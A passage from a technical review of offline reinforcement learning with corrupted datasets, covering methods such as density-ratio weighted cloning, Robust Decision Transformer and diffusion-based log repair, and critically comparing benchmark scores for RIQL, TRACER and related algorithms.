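Random faults can have a similar effect on rare actions. If the agent in the worked example had gone right only 1% of the time, nearly all the records labelled right would actually be of left moves, so their returns would be almost the same as those for left. The estimated value of right would rise from about 8 to about 10, further from the true value of 3, while its weight would rise from 0.77 to about 0.9.

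A sensor that adds the same offset to every reading leaves the log consistent. Each state is still paired with the same action, reward and return, so the conditional models fit the shifted states as well as they would fit the correct ones, and the entropy doesn't change. If somebody later repaired the sensor, the resulting policy would treat the correct readings as if they still had the offset.

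## When the clean distribution can be recovered

In the two-state example with random action labels, the agent goes left from $s_1$ 90% of the time, but left appears in only 78% of the records from that state. Other histories could also produce the 78%. The log could be clean and the agent could have gone left 78% of the time, or the agent could always have gone left while a fault replaced 44% of the labels with coin flips, since $0.56+0.44\times0.5=0.78$. A longer log wouldn't help distinguish these histories, because they all produce the same recorded frequencies.

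Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, allows only one value for it. The clean policy $\pi_b$ is not identifiable from a corrupted log alone. The rewards and next states don't settle the matter either, because every log could be a clean log from some environment. (The same ambiguity prevents an algorithm from adapting to an unknown corruption rate.)

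The table shows how the range of possible answers for $s_1$ narrows as someone learns more about the fault.

| What is known about the fault | Possible clean probability of left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 |
| It replaces labels with coin flips, at an unknown rate | 0.78 to 1 |
| It replaces 30% of labels regardless of their value, with unknown replacements | 0.69 to 1 |
| It replaces 30% of labels with coin flips | 0.90 |

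Recovery therefore needs extra information, which can be a known noise process, some data known to be clean, or structure that links the elements of a run.

### Undoing a known fault

If a fault replaces a share $q$ of the action labels with coin flips, then $\pi_B=(1-q)\pi_b+q/2$. Solving for the clean policy gives

$$\pi_b(\text{left}|s_1)=\frac{\pi_B(\text{left}|s_1)-q/2}{1-q}=\frac{0.78-0.15}{0.7}=0.9.$$

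The same calculation corrects the rewards. If left earns 1 and right earns 0, then averaged over all records from $s_1$, rewards labelled "left" contribute 0.765 and those labelled "right" contribute 0.135. The coin flips assigned 15% of the total reward of 0.9, or 0.135, to each label, so the true total is $(0.765-0.135)/0.7=0.9$ for left and $(0.135-0.135)/0.7=0$ for right. Dividing these by the clean probabilities gives the correct mean rewards of 1 and 0.

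If the assumed corruption rate is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. Assuming 20% would give 0.85, and assuming 40% would give 0.97. Dividing by $1-q$ also magnifies sampling errors, by a factor of 1.4 at a rate of 30% and by a factor of 10 at 90%. At 100%, the labels carry no information about the agent.

This calculation recovers the distribution but does not correct individual records. Of the records labelled "right" in $s_1$, 61% are still false, and the calculation does not identify them. Correcting a single record requires other information from the log, such as a next state that shows which way the agent went.

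### A small set of clean runs

An engineer may have a few runs from a supervised test, when every sensor worked. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, use such a set to decide how much to trust each run in the main log. They assume that a share $c$ of the runs (not of the records) comes from an arbitrary bad distribution and the rest from the clean one. If $p_{\rm clean}$ is the distribution of clean runs and $p$ that of the log, then for any loss $\ell$

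$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim p_{\rm clean}}[\ell(\tau)]=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim p}\left[\frac{p_{\rm clean}(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\,\ell(\tau)\right].$$

So behaviour cloning on the corrupted log would give the clean policy if each run $\tau$ had the weight $p_{\rm clean}(\tau)/p(\tau)$.

Pandian and Baheri estimate this ratio by training a discriminator, a network that takes a run as input and outputs the probability $d$ that it came from the clean set. Training uses equal numbers of runs from the two sets, so the best possible output is $d=p_{\rm clean}/(p_{\rm clean}+p)$, which gives $d/(1-d)=p_{\rm clean}/p$. The method then limits this ratio to between 0.001 and 2, fixes the weights, and trains the policy by weighted cloning.

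Suppose each run consists of one record from $s_1$, left earns 1 and right earns 0, and 30% of the action labels are random. A perfect discriminator that sees the reward gives these ratios:

| Record | Share of clean data | Share of the log | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, reward 1 | 90% | 76.5% | 1.18 |
| Left, reward 0 | 0% | 1.5% | 0 |
| Right, reward 1 | 0% | 13.5% | 0 |
| Right, reward 0 | 10% | 8.5% | 1.18 |

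The weights remove every false record and leave the clean distribution. If the discriminator received only the state and action, the ratios would be 1.15 for left and 0.45 for right. The weighted log would then have the correct policy, but 61% of its records labelled right would still be false. Such a log is enough for cloning, but not for a method that estimates values.

Weighting can't restore missing evidence, such as when an adversary has relabelled every record of an action. The method also weights whole runs, so it suits faults that damage some runs and leave others clean. The usual benchmark instead corrupts 30% of records at random, which leaves hardly any long run clean.

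### The guarantee for weighted cloning

Pandian and Baheri bound the difference between the weighted loss on the log and the loss on clean data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference for every policy in the class is at most

$$2C\,\mathfrak R_N+BC\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+B(1+C)^2\delta_d+B\,E_{\rm clip}.$$

Here $C$ is the upper limit on the weights, $N$ is the number of runs, and $B$ is the largest possible loss on a run. $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how easily the policy class can fit random noise. The first two terms are sampling error, which normally shrinks as the log grows. The third term contains the discriminator's average error $\delta_d$, and the last contains $E_{\rm clip}$, the average amount by which the limits change the true ratio.

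The true ratio is at most $1/(1-c)$, so an upper limit of $C\ge1/(1-c)$ leaves it unchanged. Pandian and Baheri describe the resulting bound as independent of the contamination rate, but $C$ has to increase with $c$, and the bound multiplies the discriminator's error by $(1+C)^2$. With the smallest such $C$, this factor is 9 at $c=0.5$, 36 at $c=0.8$ and 121 at $c=0.9$.

The experiments use $C=2$, which meets the condition only up to $c=0.5$, but they test values of $c$ up to 1. Exceeding the limit need not do much harm. For example, at $c=0.8$, if bad runs are easy to recognise, clean runs get a weight of 2 and bad runs get 0.001, so bad runs have only 0.2% of the total weight.

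At $c=1$, however, the log contains no clean runs, so the theory doesn't apply. This makes one of the largest reported gains hard to interpret. On a simulated running robot with noise in the actions of every run, weighted cloning achieved a return above 10,000, compared with about 2,500 for plain cloning. The weights could at most have favoured the less noisy runs.

Plain cloning is the only comparison that isolates the effect of the weights. Pandian and Baheri report only returns, not how accurately the discriminator separates clean runs from bad ones. Another useful control would be a policy cloned from the clean set alone, since that set contains 20% of the expert runs, which is a lot of verified data for the owner of a damaged log to have.

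The weights can also remove good data. When contamination was low and the states were slightly noisy, the method did 3–7% worse than the best alternative on two robots. A clean set from a few supervised tests may lack situations that occur in normal operation, and the discriminator would then give uncorrupted runs of those situations a low weight.

### Robust Decision Transformer

Robust Decision Transformer (RDT), from Xu and colleagues, uses the other steps of a run to infer what a corrupted entry should have been, so it doesn't need a set of clean data.

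Xu and colleagues extend the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action in a run much as a language model predicts the next word. The inputs are recent states, recent actions and the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end of the run. Their version uses sequences of 20 steps. The model learns no value function, so errors can't build up through Bellman targets, but a false reward still changes the return-to-go of every earlier step. In a run of 1,000 steps with the benchmark's random reward corruption, about 300 false rewards add noise with a standard deviation of about 300 to the first return-to-go.

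RDT also predicts rewards and adds three techniques.

**Embedding dropout** is meant to limit the effect of false inputs. The model turns each state, action and return-to-go into a vector called an embedding. During training, it sets a random 10–20% of the vector's entries to zero so that the prediction doesn't depend too heavily on any one entry. In a test with corrupted states, this worked better than dropping whole states or individual state coordinates. Dropping half or more of the entries could worsen performance.

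**Gaussian-weighted learning** deals with false actions and rewards as prediction targets. If $\delta$ is the distance between the predicted and the recorded action, the record's squared error gets the weight

$$w=e^{-\beta_a\delta^2}.$$

The constant $\beta_a$ is unrelated to IQL's $\beta$. At $\beta_a=1$, the weight is 0.78 for an error of 0.5, 0.37 for an error of 1 and 0.02 for an error of 2. This weight shrinks the effect of a distant record towards zero, whereas the Huber loss only limits it. Like UWMSG's weights, $w$ stays fixed during each update.

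Records that resemble the majority get larger weights. When left is coded as −1, right as +1, and the state $s_1$ is the only input, the prediction on the log with random action labels settles at about −0.99, compared with a clean average of −0.80.

**Iterative data correction** changes the log itself. During training, RDT tracks the mean $\mu_\delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\delta$ of the prediction errors. Starting halfway through training, it uses the score $z=(\delta-\mu_\delta)/\sigma_\delta$ to find records with unusually large errors. It permanently replaces the recorded action or reward in these records with the prediction, and recomputes the return-to-go after changing a reward.

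As printed, the test for an unusual error flags a record if $z>h\,\sigma_\delta$, with $h$ between 5 and 6 in the main experiments, even though $z$ is already in units of $\sigma_\delta$. The ordinary test, $z>5$, would flag too few records, because at most 1 in 26 records in any set can have a $z$ above 5. If the model predicted every clean action perfectly and the false ones had uniform noise in one dimension, the largest possible $z$ at a corruption rate of 30% would be about 3. The printed test has a lower threshold when errors are small, but that threshold changes with the units of the action. Anyone reusing the method would need to check which test the code applies.

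A corrected action has almost no effect as a training target at first, because the model already predicts it, so correcting the label is similar to deleting it. But the action is also an input to later predictions, and there the correction replaces a false action with a plausible one, whereas deletion would leave a gap.

### What RDT's corrections recover

Xu and colleagues found that, under action corruption, the mean squared error between the corrected actions and the originals fell to nearly zero during training. When correction started, 80–90% of the actions the method flagged were corrupted, compared with the 30% that random flagging would give. They don't report how many corrupted actions the method missed.

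To isolate the effect of the correction step, the researchers added it to a Decision Transformer that predicts rewards, and separately removed it from the full method. Both tests, on a walking robot, a kitchen task and a robot hand, indicate that correction helps. The Gaussian weights seemed to contribute the most, particularly when rewards were corrupted.

In the experiments, RDT corrects actions only when the actions are corrupted, and rewards only when the rewards are. This requires knowing which parts of the data are corrupted, which the owner of a real log may not know.

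Xu and colleagues' method doesn't correct states. States often have many more coordinates than actions (60 against 9 in the kitchen tasks), and predicting them requires a model of how the environment behaves. When Xu and colleagues tried correcting states, the scores fell.

### How a diffusion model can learn from a corrupted log

*Ambient Diffusion-Guided Dataset Recovery* (ADG; Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses corrupted states. It repairs a log before reinforcement learning starts, so any offline algorithm can use the result. The method works on slices of 11 consecutive steps. Depending on the fault, each step in a slice contains either only the state or the state, action and reward.

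A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training starts with a clean sample $x^0$ and adds Gaussian noise in stages. After $k$ stages, the sample is

$$x^k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x^0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $k$ grows. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x^k,k)$ learns to predict $\epsilon$. By removing the predicted noise stage by stage, the trained model can turn a noisy sample into one that resembles the training data.

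If the training data are corrupted, the model learns to reproduce the corruption. Ambient diffusion, an earlier technique for images, avoids this when every training sample contains the same amount of Gaussian noise. Suppose the samples arrive with as much noise as stage $k_a$ would have given them. The training procedure adds more noise to reach a later stage $k$, then asks the network to predict the sample as it was at stage $k_a$. The loss is

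$$\mathbb E\left\|\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{k_a}}{\bar\alpha_k}}\,x^k-\frac{\bar\alpha_{k_a}-\bar\alpha_k}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{k_a}\bar\alpha_k(1-\bar\alpha_k)}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x^k,k)-x^{k_a}\right\|^2.$$

The first two terms together are the network's estimate of $x^{k_a}$. For Gaussian noise, the best estimate of $x^{k_a}$ determines the best estimate of $\epsilon$, the noise relative to the clean sample. The network can therefore learn to predict the noise at every stage after $k_a$ without access to $x^0$.

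A partly corrupted log doesn't meet the condition, because only some of its entries are noisy. ADG adds noise to every entry, up to stage 30 of 100. At that stage, clean entries have a noise variance of $1-\bar\alpha$. If the fault added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\iota$, corrupted entries have a noise variance of $1-\bar\alpha+\iota^2\bar\alpha$. When $\bar\alpha$ is small, the added noise hides most of the difference. With $\iota=1$ and $\bar\alpha=0.1$, for example, the variances are 1.0 for corrupted entries and 0.9 for clean ones. A later stage hides more of the difference but also more of the data.

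### Finding and repairing suspect steps

ADG then gives the trained network each slice without the extra noise, shrunk by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$, and asks how much noise it contains at stage 30. For a clean slice, the ideal answer is zero. For a corrupted one, the ideal answer is the corruption multiplied by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha/(1-\bar\alpha)}$. The score of a step is the squared size of the noise predicted at the centre of its slice. If the network's own errors have variance $\sigma^2$, corruption raises the expected score by a factor of

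$$1+\frac{\iota^2\,\bar\alpha}{(1-\bar\alpha)\,\sigma^2}.$$

With $\iota=1$, $\bar\alpha=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.5$, corrupted steps score five times as high as clean ones on average. The formula also explains why ADG runs this test at stage 30, the earliest stage it has trained on, where $\bar\alpha$ is largest.

The method rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and flags every step above 0.20. If the highest score in the log sets the scale, a single extreme reading could keep every other step from being flagged. This happens when its score is more than five times the next highest, because every other step then falls below 0.20.

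A second diffusion model, trained in the standard way, repairs the flagged steps. It learns from slices whose centre step passed the test, and the training loss excludes any other step in the slice that failed. ADG treats each flagged slice as a sample at stage 30 and uses the second model to remove the noise. It then puts only the repaired centre step back into the log and leaves the unflagged steps unchanged.

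Tests of the separate parts support this design. A detector trained with the ordinary diffusion loss soon fitted the corrupted samples and began to miss them, while one trained with the ambient loss missed far fewer. Using one model for both detection and repair gave lower scores than using a separate model for each.

Slice length matters most for recovery. Detection and repair were both much worse with one-step slices than with seven-step slices, and going beyond seven steps made little difference, so the information used for repair comes largely from neighbouring steps. ADG needs real runs to be regular in a way that the corruption is not, although Liu and colleagues describe it as needing no external information.

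They also used clean data to choose the settings. On the log of a walking robot, a threshold of 0.20 gave the lowest error against the original data and the best scores, but someone with only a corrupted log could not compute either the error or the scores.

### Whether ADG's theory covers an attacker

The theorem behind ADG's training says that for any bounded noise level $\iota$, a late enough stage brings the corrupted distribution as close to the clean one as desired, measured by KL divergence. For each coordinate, the divergence is at most

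$$\tfrac12\left[\log f+\tfrac1f-1\right],\qquad f=1+\frac{\iota^2\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}.$$

At $\iota=1$, this is about 0.097 for $\bar\alpha=0.5$ and 0.0027 for $\bar\alpha=0.1$. The contributions from each coordinate add up, so for a slice of 110 numbers the limits are about 11 and 0.3. Liu and colleagues assume that the network learns effectively when the divergence is below some threshold, but they don't say how large the threshold is or define "effectively".

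The proofs require independent Gaussian noise with a mean of zero. The main experiments instead use uniform noise, replace rewards with random numbers, or let an attacker search for harmful changes. Only an additional test uses Gaussian noise, and it replaces the rewards with that noise instead of adding the noise to them.

Part of the theorem still holds if the attacker must keep each change small. If the attacker shifts a coordinate by a fixed amount $v$, the divergence is $\bar\alpha v^2/\big(2(1-\bar\alpha)\big)$, which also approaches zero at late stages. For $v=1$ and $\bar\alpha=0.1$ it is 0.056, about 20 times the divergence for Gaussian noise of the same size. ADG would need a later stage to hide such a shift equally well, and would lose more of the data.

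The argument for detection is harder to extend to an attacker's changes, because they may not make a step disagree with its neighbours as independent noise does. If the attacker shifts similar states in similar directions, the shifted states form a pattern that the network can learn as part of the data. An attacker who knew about ADG could also look for changes that score below the threshold. The benchmark attacker tries only to lower the value estimate, not to avoid detection.

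The results are consistent with repair helping less against attacks than against random corruption. Averaged over 12 datasets, repairing randomly corrupted states raised IQL's score from 24.9 to 37.4. Repairing adversarially corrupted states raised it from 32.2 to 37.9, although the attack had also done less damage. Liu and colleagues measured how close the repaired states were to the clean data for random noise in one walking robot's states. For attacks they report only returns, so the higher score doesn't show how close the repaired states came to the originals.

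### Deleting records instead

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an overview from August 2026, lists filtering among the first approaches to try on a corrupted log, along with robust sequence modelling and uncertainty diagnostics. Filtering is simpler than repair and adds no made-up data, but it removes correct entries along with false ones. With 30% of the states false, it would delete about half of the transitions. If a sequence model requires 20 correct states in a row, fewer than 1 in 1,000 starting points in the log would be usable.

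Liu and colleagues tested whether repairing corrupted steps adds anything to detecting them. They trained IQL and RIQL on a log without the steps that ADG flagged, but deleting those steps didn't consistently help. They then also deleted the corrupted steps that ADG had missed, which requires knowing which steps are corrupted. The repaired log still gave better results. Since the log with deletions contained no false states, the advantage of repair must come from the data it keeps.

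ADG can also fill in missing actions. When Liu and colleagues set 30% of the actions to zero, the score on a running robot fell from 38.9 to 3.8, and repairing the data with ADG raised it to 31.3. On a hopping robot and a walking robot, the repair recovered a little under half of the loss.

*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) applies a similar scheme to imitation learning, but can flag the state and action in each pair separately. It finds suspect elements using a standard outlier test and an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. Diffusion models trained on the remaining elements then restore the suspect ones. If only the action is suspect, the method keeps the recorded state, which limits the damage from a false alarm to one element.

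### Errors that repair adds

Any detector flags some clean records. Suppose one catches 90% of the corrupted records and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. If 30% of the records are corrupted, 21% of those the repair changes were clean. If only 1% are corrupted, that share rises to 92%. Similarly, lowering ADG's threshold alters more clean steps, while raising it leaves more corrupted steps in the log and in the second model's training data.

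The average result can hide these losses. On a reduced log of a walking robot with Gaussian noise in the states, ADG lowered IQL's score from 15.3 to 6.7, although it raised the average score over six datasets by almost half.

Rare behaviour is especially at risk, because unusual records and false ones can look alike. In the two-state example, suppose that going right in $s_1$ earns 10, going left earns 1, and the agent goes right only 10% of the time. A method that replaces every unusual action with the most common one would relabel all the "right" records as left, raising the mean reward for left from 1 to $0.9\times1+0.1\times10=1.9$. This would correct every false "right" label, but it would also remove the better action from the log, so weighted imitation could never learn it.

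A diffusion model can make a similar mistake with states. If a robot rarely falls, the model may treat the abrupt change at the start of a fall as noise and produce a repaired state in which the robot is still upright. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that environments with sudden changes or rare rewards may be difficult for ADG because it relies on consistency over short periods.

Repair can also introduce errors into an accurate log. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaces 20–40% of the actions with random ones during data collection and tests how well several algorithms learn from the result. If the robot carried out the random actions, the log is accurate, and replacing them with more typical actions would pair the recorded consequences with actions that didn't cause them. Replacing deliberate exploratory actions would cause the same error and remove what is often the only evidence about alternatives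 to the usual policy.

Later methods may be unable to detect such mistakes. A repaired step is consistent with its neighbours by design, so an ensemble of Q networks may disagree less about it than about the original. RIQL's uncertainty penalty would then shrink even if the repair was wrong. Keeping the original entry and a flag next to each repaired value would let later users give repaired records less weight or undo the changes.

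## What the benchmark experiments show

On full-size logs, RIQL clearly performs much better than IQL when records are corrupted. TRACER scores slightly higher than RIQL when one element is corrupted, but the difference is small compared with the variation between training runs. TRACER's advantage is larger when all four elements are corrupted. On small logs, or when the data is stored as whole runs, RIQL can lose its lead over simpler methods.

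### The common test

Yang, Zhong and colleagues developed RIQL, and Yang, Wang and colleagues developed TRACER. Both groups use the same basic test. They take D4RL's "medium-replay" logs for three simulated robots that run, walk and hop (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper). Each log records an agent's experience while it was still learning, so it mixes clumsy and competent behaviour. The researchers corrupt one element in 30% of the records at a scale of 1, using the random and adversarial procedures described earlier.

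Each algorithm trains on the corrupted log for three million updates. The researchers then run the finished policy in the uncorrupted simulator and convert its return to a normalised score:

$$100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of an expert}-\text{return of a random policy}}.$$

A random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. The scores in the next table are averages over the three robots and the four elements, with four random seeds for each combination.

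| Method | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.7 | 20.5 |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 21.7 |
| CQL | 35.5 | 26.6 |
| IQL | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| RIQL | 60.0 | 56.2 |
| TRACER | 61.1 | 58.1 |

A good score on clean data doesn't predict a good score on corrupted data. Yang, Zhong and colleagues report that random corruption reduced EDAC's performance by 68.5% and RIQL's by 17.0%, relative to clean data. These losses imply clean-data scores of about 75 for EDAC and 72 for RIQL, so EDAC, the pessimistic method, would have looked slightly better in tests on clean data alone.

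### Results for each element

The averages hide large differences between the four elements. Each number below is the mean over the three robots.

| Corrupted element | EDAC | IQL | RIQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, random | 1.0 | 33.5 | 39.4 | 43.2 |
| States, adversarial | 12.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 | 57.1 |
| Actions, random | 77.1 | 63.3 | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| Actions, adversarial | 33.4 | 31.0 | 53.8 | 56.6 |
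| Rewards, random | 15.2 | 59.1 | 70.5 | 70.4 |
| Rewards, adversarial | 39.6 | 57.8 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Next states, random | 0.7 | 18.6 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| Next states, adversarial | 1.2 | 9.3 | 54.0 | 53.8 |

Experiments with corrupted next states account for about 60% of RIQL's gain over IQL under random corruption and about half under adversarial corruption. This fits the explanation that heavy-tailed targets are IQL's main weakness and that the Huber loss limits their effect.

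Random noise in the states is the hardest case for both RIQL and TRACER. Yang, Zhong and colleagues suggest that it adds another distribution shift, since the policy learns from noisy states but acts on clean ones.

RIQL does better when an attacker chooses the changes to the states than when the changes are random. The attack targets EDAC's value estimates, so the changes it finds may not be the ones that harm RIQL most. RIQL's settings also differ between the two tests. "Adversarial" therefore describes how the researchers chose the changes, which don't necessarily do more harm than random ones.

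### TRACER against RIQL

TRACER's small lead comes entirely from corrupted states and actions. With corrupted rewards and next states, it is level with RIQL or slightly behind.

Yang, Wang and colleagues report that TRACER outperforms RIQL in 18 of the 24 combinations of robot, corrupted element and type of corruption. By the printed scores, it is ahead in 16, level in two and behind in six. In 20 of the 24, the difference is smaller than the sum of the two methods' printed errors. In the other four, TRACER is clearly better with random noise in HalfCheetah's states and with attacked states on Hopper, and RIQL with both kinds of reward corruption on HalfCheetah.

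Averaging over 12 combinations reduces the noise, but not enough to distinguish the methods. If the printed errors are standard errors, TRACER's average lead is 1.0 ± 1.9 points under random corruption and 1.9 ± 3.4 under adversarial corruption. If the errors are standard deviations across the four seeds, the uncertainties halve, but each lead is still about one standard error. Treating the printed errors as standard errors, RIQL leads IQL by 16.4 ± 3.2 points under random corruption.

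The comparison also has some confounds. The single-element scores for IQL and RIQL in the TRACER paper match those in the RIQL paper to the last digit, so Yang, Wang and colleagues seem to have copied them instead of retraining the methods. TRACER's learning rate was 0.001 and RIQL's was 0.0003, and TRACER's target networks followed the trained ones ten times as fast as RIQL's did. The TRACER paper says it took the Huber threshold, the number of networks and the quantile from RIQL, but all three match RIQL's in only 5 of the 24 combinations.

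The choice of threshold alone can determine which method scores higher. In an extra test on Hopper with attacked rewards, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.01 raised TRACER's score from 51.3 to 82.2. RIQL scored 65.8 in the main comparison. The extra test used only two seeds and smaller training batches, but the 31-point range is far larger than the difference between the methods' average scores.

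Repeating an experiment can change the results just as much. UWMSG averages 34.0 under random corruption in the RIQL paper and 27.5 in the TRACER paper. On Hopper with noisy actions, the two papers report 82.0 and 53.4 for UWMSG on nominally the same test.

### All four elements corrupted

The stronger evidence for TRACER comes from logs with all four elements corrupted, each at a rate of 30%. Behaviour cloning averages 16.0 across the three robots and both types of corruption, compared with 18.3 for IQL, 20.3 for RIQL and 24.5 for TRACER.

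TRACER has the highest score on every robot under both types of corruption. Its lead over RIQL exceeds the combined reported errors in three of the six cases: HalfCheetah with random corruption and Walker2d with both types. On Walker2d with adversarial corruption, however, RIQL scores 9.2, below IQL's 16.6, and TRACER's 17.2 is within the error of IQL's score.

Yang, Wang and colleagues describe the average gain over RIQL as 21.1%, which is 4.3 points. Behaviour cloning ignores rewards and next states, so corrupting either leaves its scores at their clean-data average of 23.8. With all four elements corrupted, the best method therefore does about as well as copying the actions in a clean log.

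TRACER's lead is much larger on the "medium-expert" logs, half of which come from an expert. With random corruption in all four elements, the scores were:

| Log | IQL | RIQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 20.6 | 23.6 | 47.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 1.4 | 3.9 | 55.5 |

These differences are much larger than the reported errors, but the comparison leaves out behaviour cloning, which does well on expert data. Yang, Zhong and colleagues tested behaviour cloning on the same logs with one element corrupted. On Walker2d it scored 106.2 with noisy states and 89.5 with noisy actions, and on Hopper it scored 52.7 and 50.4 respectively.

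Both kinds of noise together would probably lower these scores somewhat. On Walker2d's medium-replay log, cloning scored 13.8 with all four elements corrupted, between its scores with noisy states alone (9.6) and noisy actions alone (18.1). Cloning might therefore beat all three methods on Walker2d's medium-expert log and come close to TRACER on Hopper's.

In two mazes with milder corruption, IQL and RIQL never reached the goal, while TRACER scored 7.5 and 6.6. TRACER also did better than both in a simulated driving task.

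### More corruption and larger errors

Yang, Wang and colleagues varied the corruption rate on Hopper's medium-replay log, again with random corruption in all four elements:

| Rate per element | Records altered | RIQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 43.9 ± 10.3 | 79.6 ± 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 59% | 55.9 ± 5.7 | 64.0 ± 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 76% | 22.5 ± 10.0 | 28.8 ± 7.1 |
| 0.4 | 87% | 21.6 ± 6.2 | 25.9 ± 2.2 |
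| 0.5 | 94% | 15.6 ± 1.8 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |

TRACER's lead is largest when most records are intact. At a corruption rate of 0.5, it scores about the same as cloning the clean log, which gives 19.5 on this robot. RIQL scores higher at 0.2 than at 0.1, although more corruption is unlikely to help. Differences between seeds, or settings that suit one rate better, may explain this. The experiment at 0.1, where TRACER leads by 36 points, is therefore worth repeating with more seeds.

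Yang, Zhong and colleagues tested Walker2d logs with one corrupted element, varying the corruption rate from 0 to 0.5. RIQL was the most robust method overall, especially with corrupted rewards and next states. EDAC and MSG lost much of their performance at a rate of only 0.1, except when the actions were corrupted.

Doubling the size of the errors on Walker2d and Hopper, with the rate still at 30%, hardly changed RIQL's average when the errors were random (70.5 to 71.6), but lowered it from 66.0 to 46.6 when they were adversarial. The largest drop was for attacked actions on Walker2d, from 66.1 to 7.9.

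Doubling the random noise in Walker2d's states unexpectedly raised RIQL's score from 28.4 to 50.3. Larger errors may be easier for the networks to treat as outliers, but a different choice of settings could also raise the score.

### Smaller logs

Xu and colleagues mostly test Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) on much smaller logs. They keep 10% of the runs for the three robots and 1% for a simulated robot hand, and add three kitchen tasks whose logs are already small. They corrupt states, actions or rewards at a rate of 30%. Their averages are comparable with one another, but not with those in the earlier tables.

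| Method | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 31.1 | 25.5 |
| RIQL | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| RDT | 57.8 | 54.3 |

RIQL beat cloning by 36 points on the full-size logs but fell slightly behind it on the smaller logs under random corruption. Learning values from a small log is difficult even without corruption, so corruption may not be the only cause of the drop.

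Under random corruption, the ordinary Decision Transformer, which has no special protection against false records, achieved about half of RDT's advantage over behaviour cloning. When Xu and colleagues added RDT's Gaussian weights to behaviour cloning, its average score rose by only 2.6 points. They also gave RIQL's policy a transformer network, which helped considerably, particularly on the robot hand, but RDT remained better overall. Some of the difference between the published methods therefore comes from network architecture.

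Yang, Zhong and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on the three full-size logs, where it averaged 46.0 under random corruption, compared with 60.0 for RIQL. With noisy states it scored 51.1 to RIQL's 39.4, perhaps because the Decision Transformer can use earlier states to compensate for a false one. With noisy actions it scored only 20.7, while RIQL scored 72.7. The better method can therefore depend on which element is corrupt.

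### Repaired logs

Liu and colleagues compared five algorithms before and after ADG repaired the logs. Their 12 tasks include both full-size and reduced logs, with corruption in either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards together. The next table shows average scores for four of the algorithms before and after repair.

| Method | States, random | All three, random | States, adversarial | All three, adversarial |
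|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
| RDT | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

Repair raised every average in the table, and IQL on a repaired log always did better than RIQL on an unrepaired one. Some individual tasks were exceptions. On a hammering task with attacked states, for example, repair lowered RDT's score from 116.6 to 93.4.

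Before repair, IQL matches or beats RIQL in three of the four columns, the opposite of the main benchmark's result. The smaller logs don't fully explain this, because IQL also leads on the full-size logs of the three robots with noisy states. There, IQL averages 28.1 and RIQL 22.7, whereas Yang, Zhong and colleagues reported 33.5 for IQL and 39.4 for RIQL. The difference may arise because Liu and colleagues store whole runs, where each false state affects two transitions, or because RIQL's settings suit the original test better. In either case, RIQL's advantage depends on details that a user might not think to check, such as how the log is stored.

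The RIQL, RDT and ADG papers share authors, and some of the unrepaired scores in the ADG paper are identical to those in the RDT paper, so these results are not independent replications. However, researchers with a stake in RIQL had little reason to make it look worse than IQL.

Other published tests use different mixtures of tasks and corruption, so Xu and Chen's scores for sharpness-aware minimisation can't be compared with those in the main benchmark. *Drift Q-Learning* uses another benchmark, OGBench, and inserts random actions during data collection, so its results provide little evidence about logs altered afterwards.

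### Tuning on the clean environment

TRACER's settings, like RIQL's, vary with the robot, the corrupted element and the type of corruption. Its quantile ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 and its Huber threshold from 0.001 to 1. The main scores therefore reflect well-chosen settings, which someone with a corrupted dataset may be unable to find.

Choosing the best result from a search can also inflate the score. Yang, Zhong and colleagues searched over 24 combinations of settings for RIQL. If all 24 were equally good and each measured average had an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would look about 10 points better than it was. Using new seeds for the final evaluation would remove this bias. The size of RIQL's lead over IQL, whose two main settings stayed fixed, is therefore less certain than the error bars indicate.

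A more realistic test would use the same settings for every robot and every kind of corruption, or choose the settings using only the corrupted log. Yang, Zhong and colleagues mention that RIQL needs less tuning with a Gaussian policy, which outputs a distribution over actions, than with the deterministic policy in their main results. The Gaussian version might therefore be the better choice in practice, even if its best score is lower.

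### Artificial noise and unmeasured recovery

All of the scores above come from simulator logs to which researchers added errors. They chose the records to corrupt at random, and in the random tests each error is independent of the others. Real faults often persist or gradually worsen. A loose sensor may give wrong readings for an hour, and its errors may depend on the robot's speed. Neighbouring records would then agree with one another, and several of these methods rely on disagreement between neighbouring records to detect errors.

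Engineers could test this by recording the same runs with a faulty sensor and a reliable one. The first log would contain real errors, and the second would provide the clean data for comparison.

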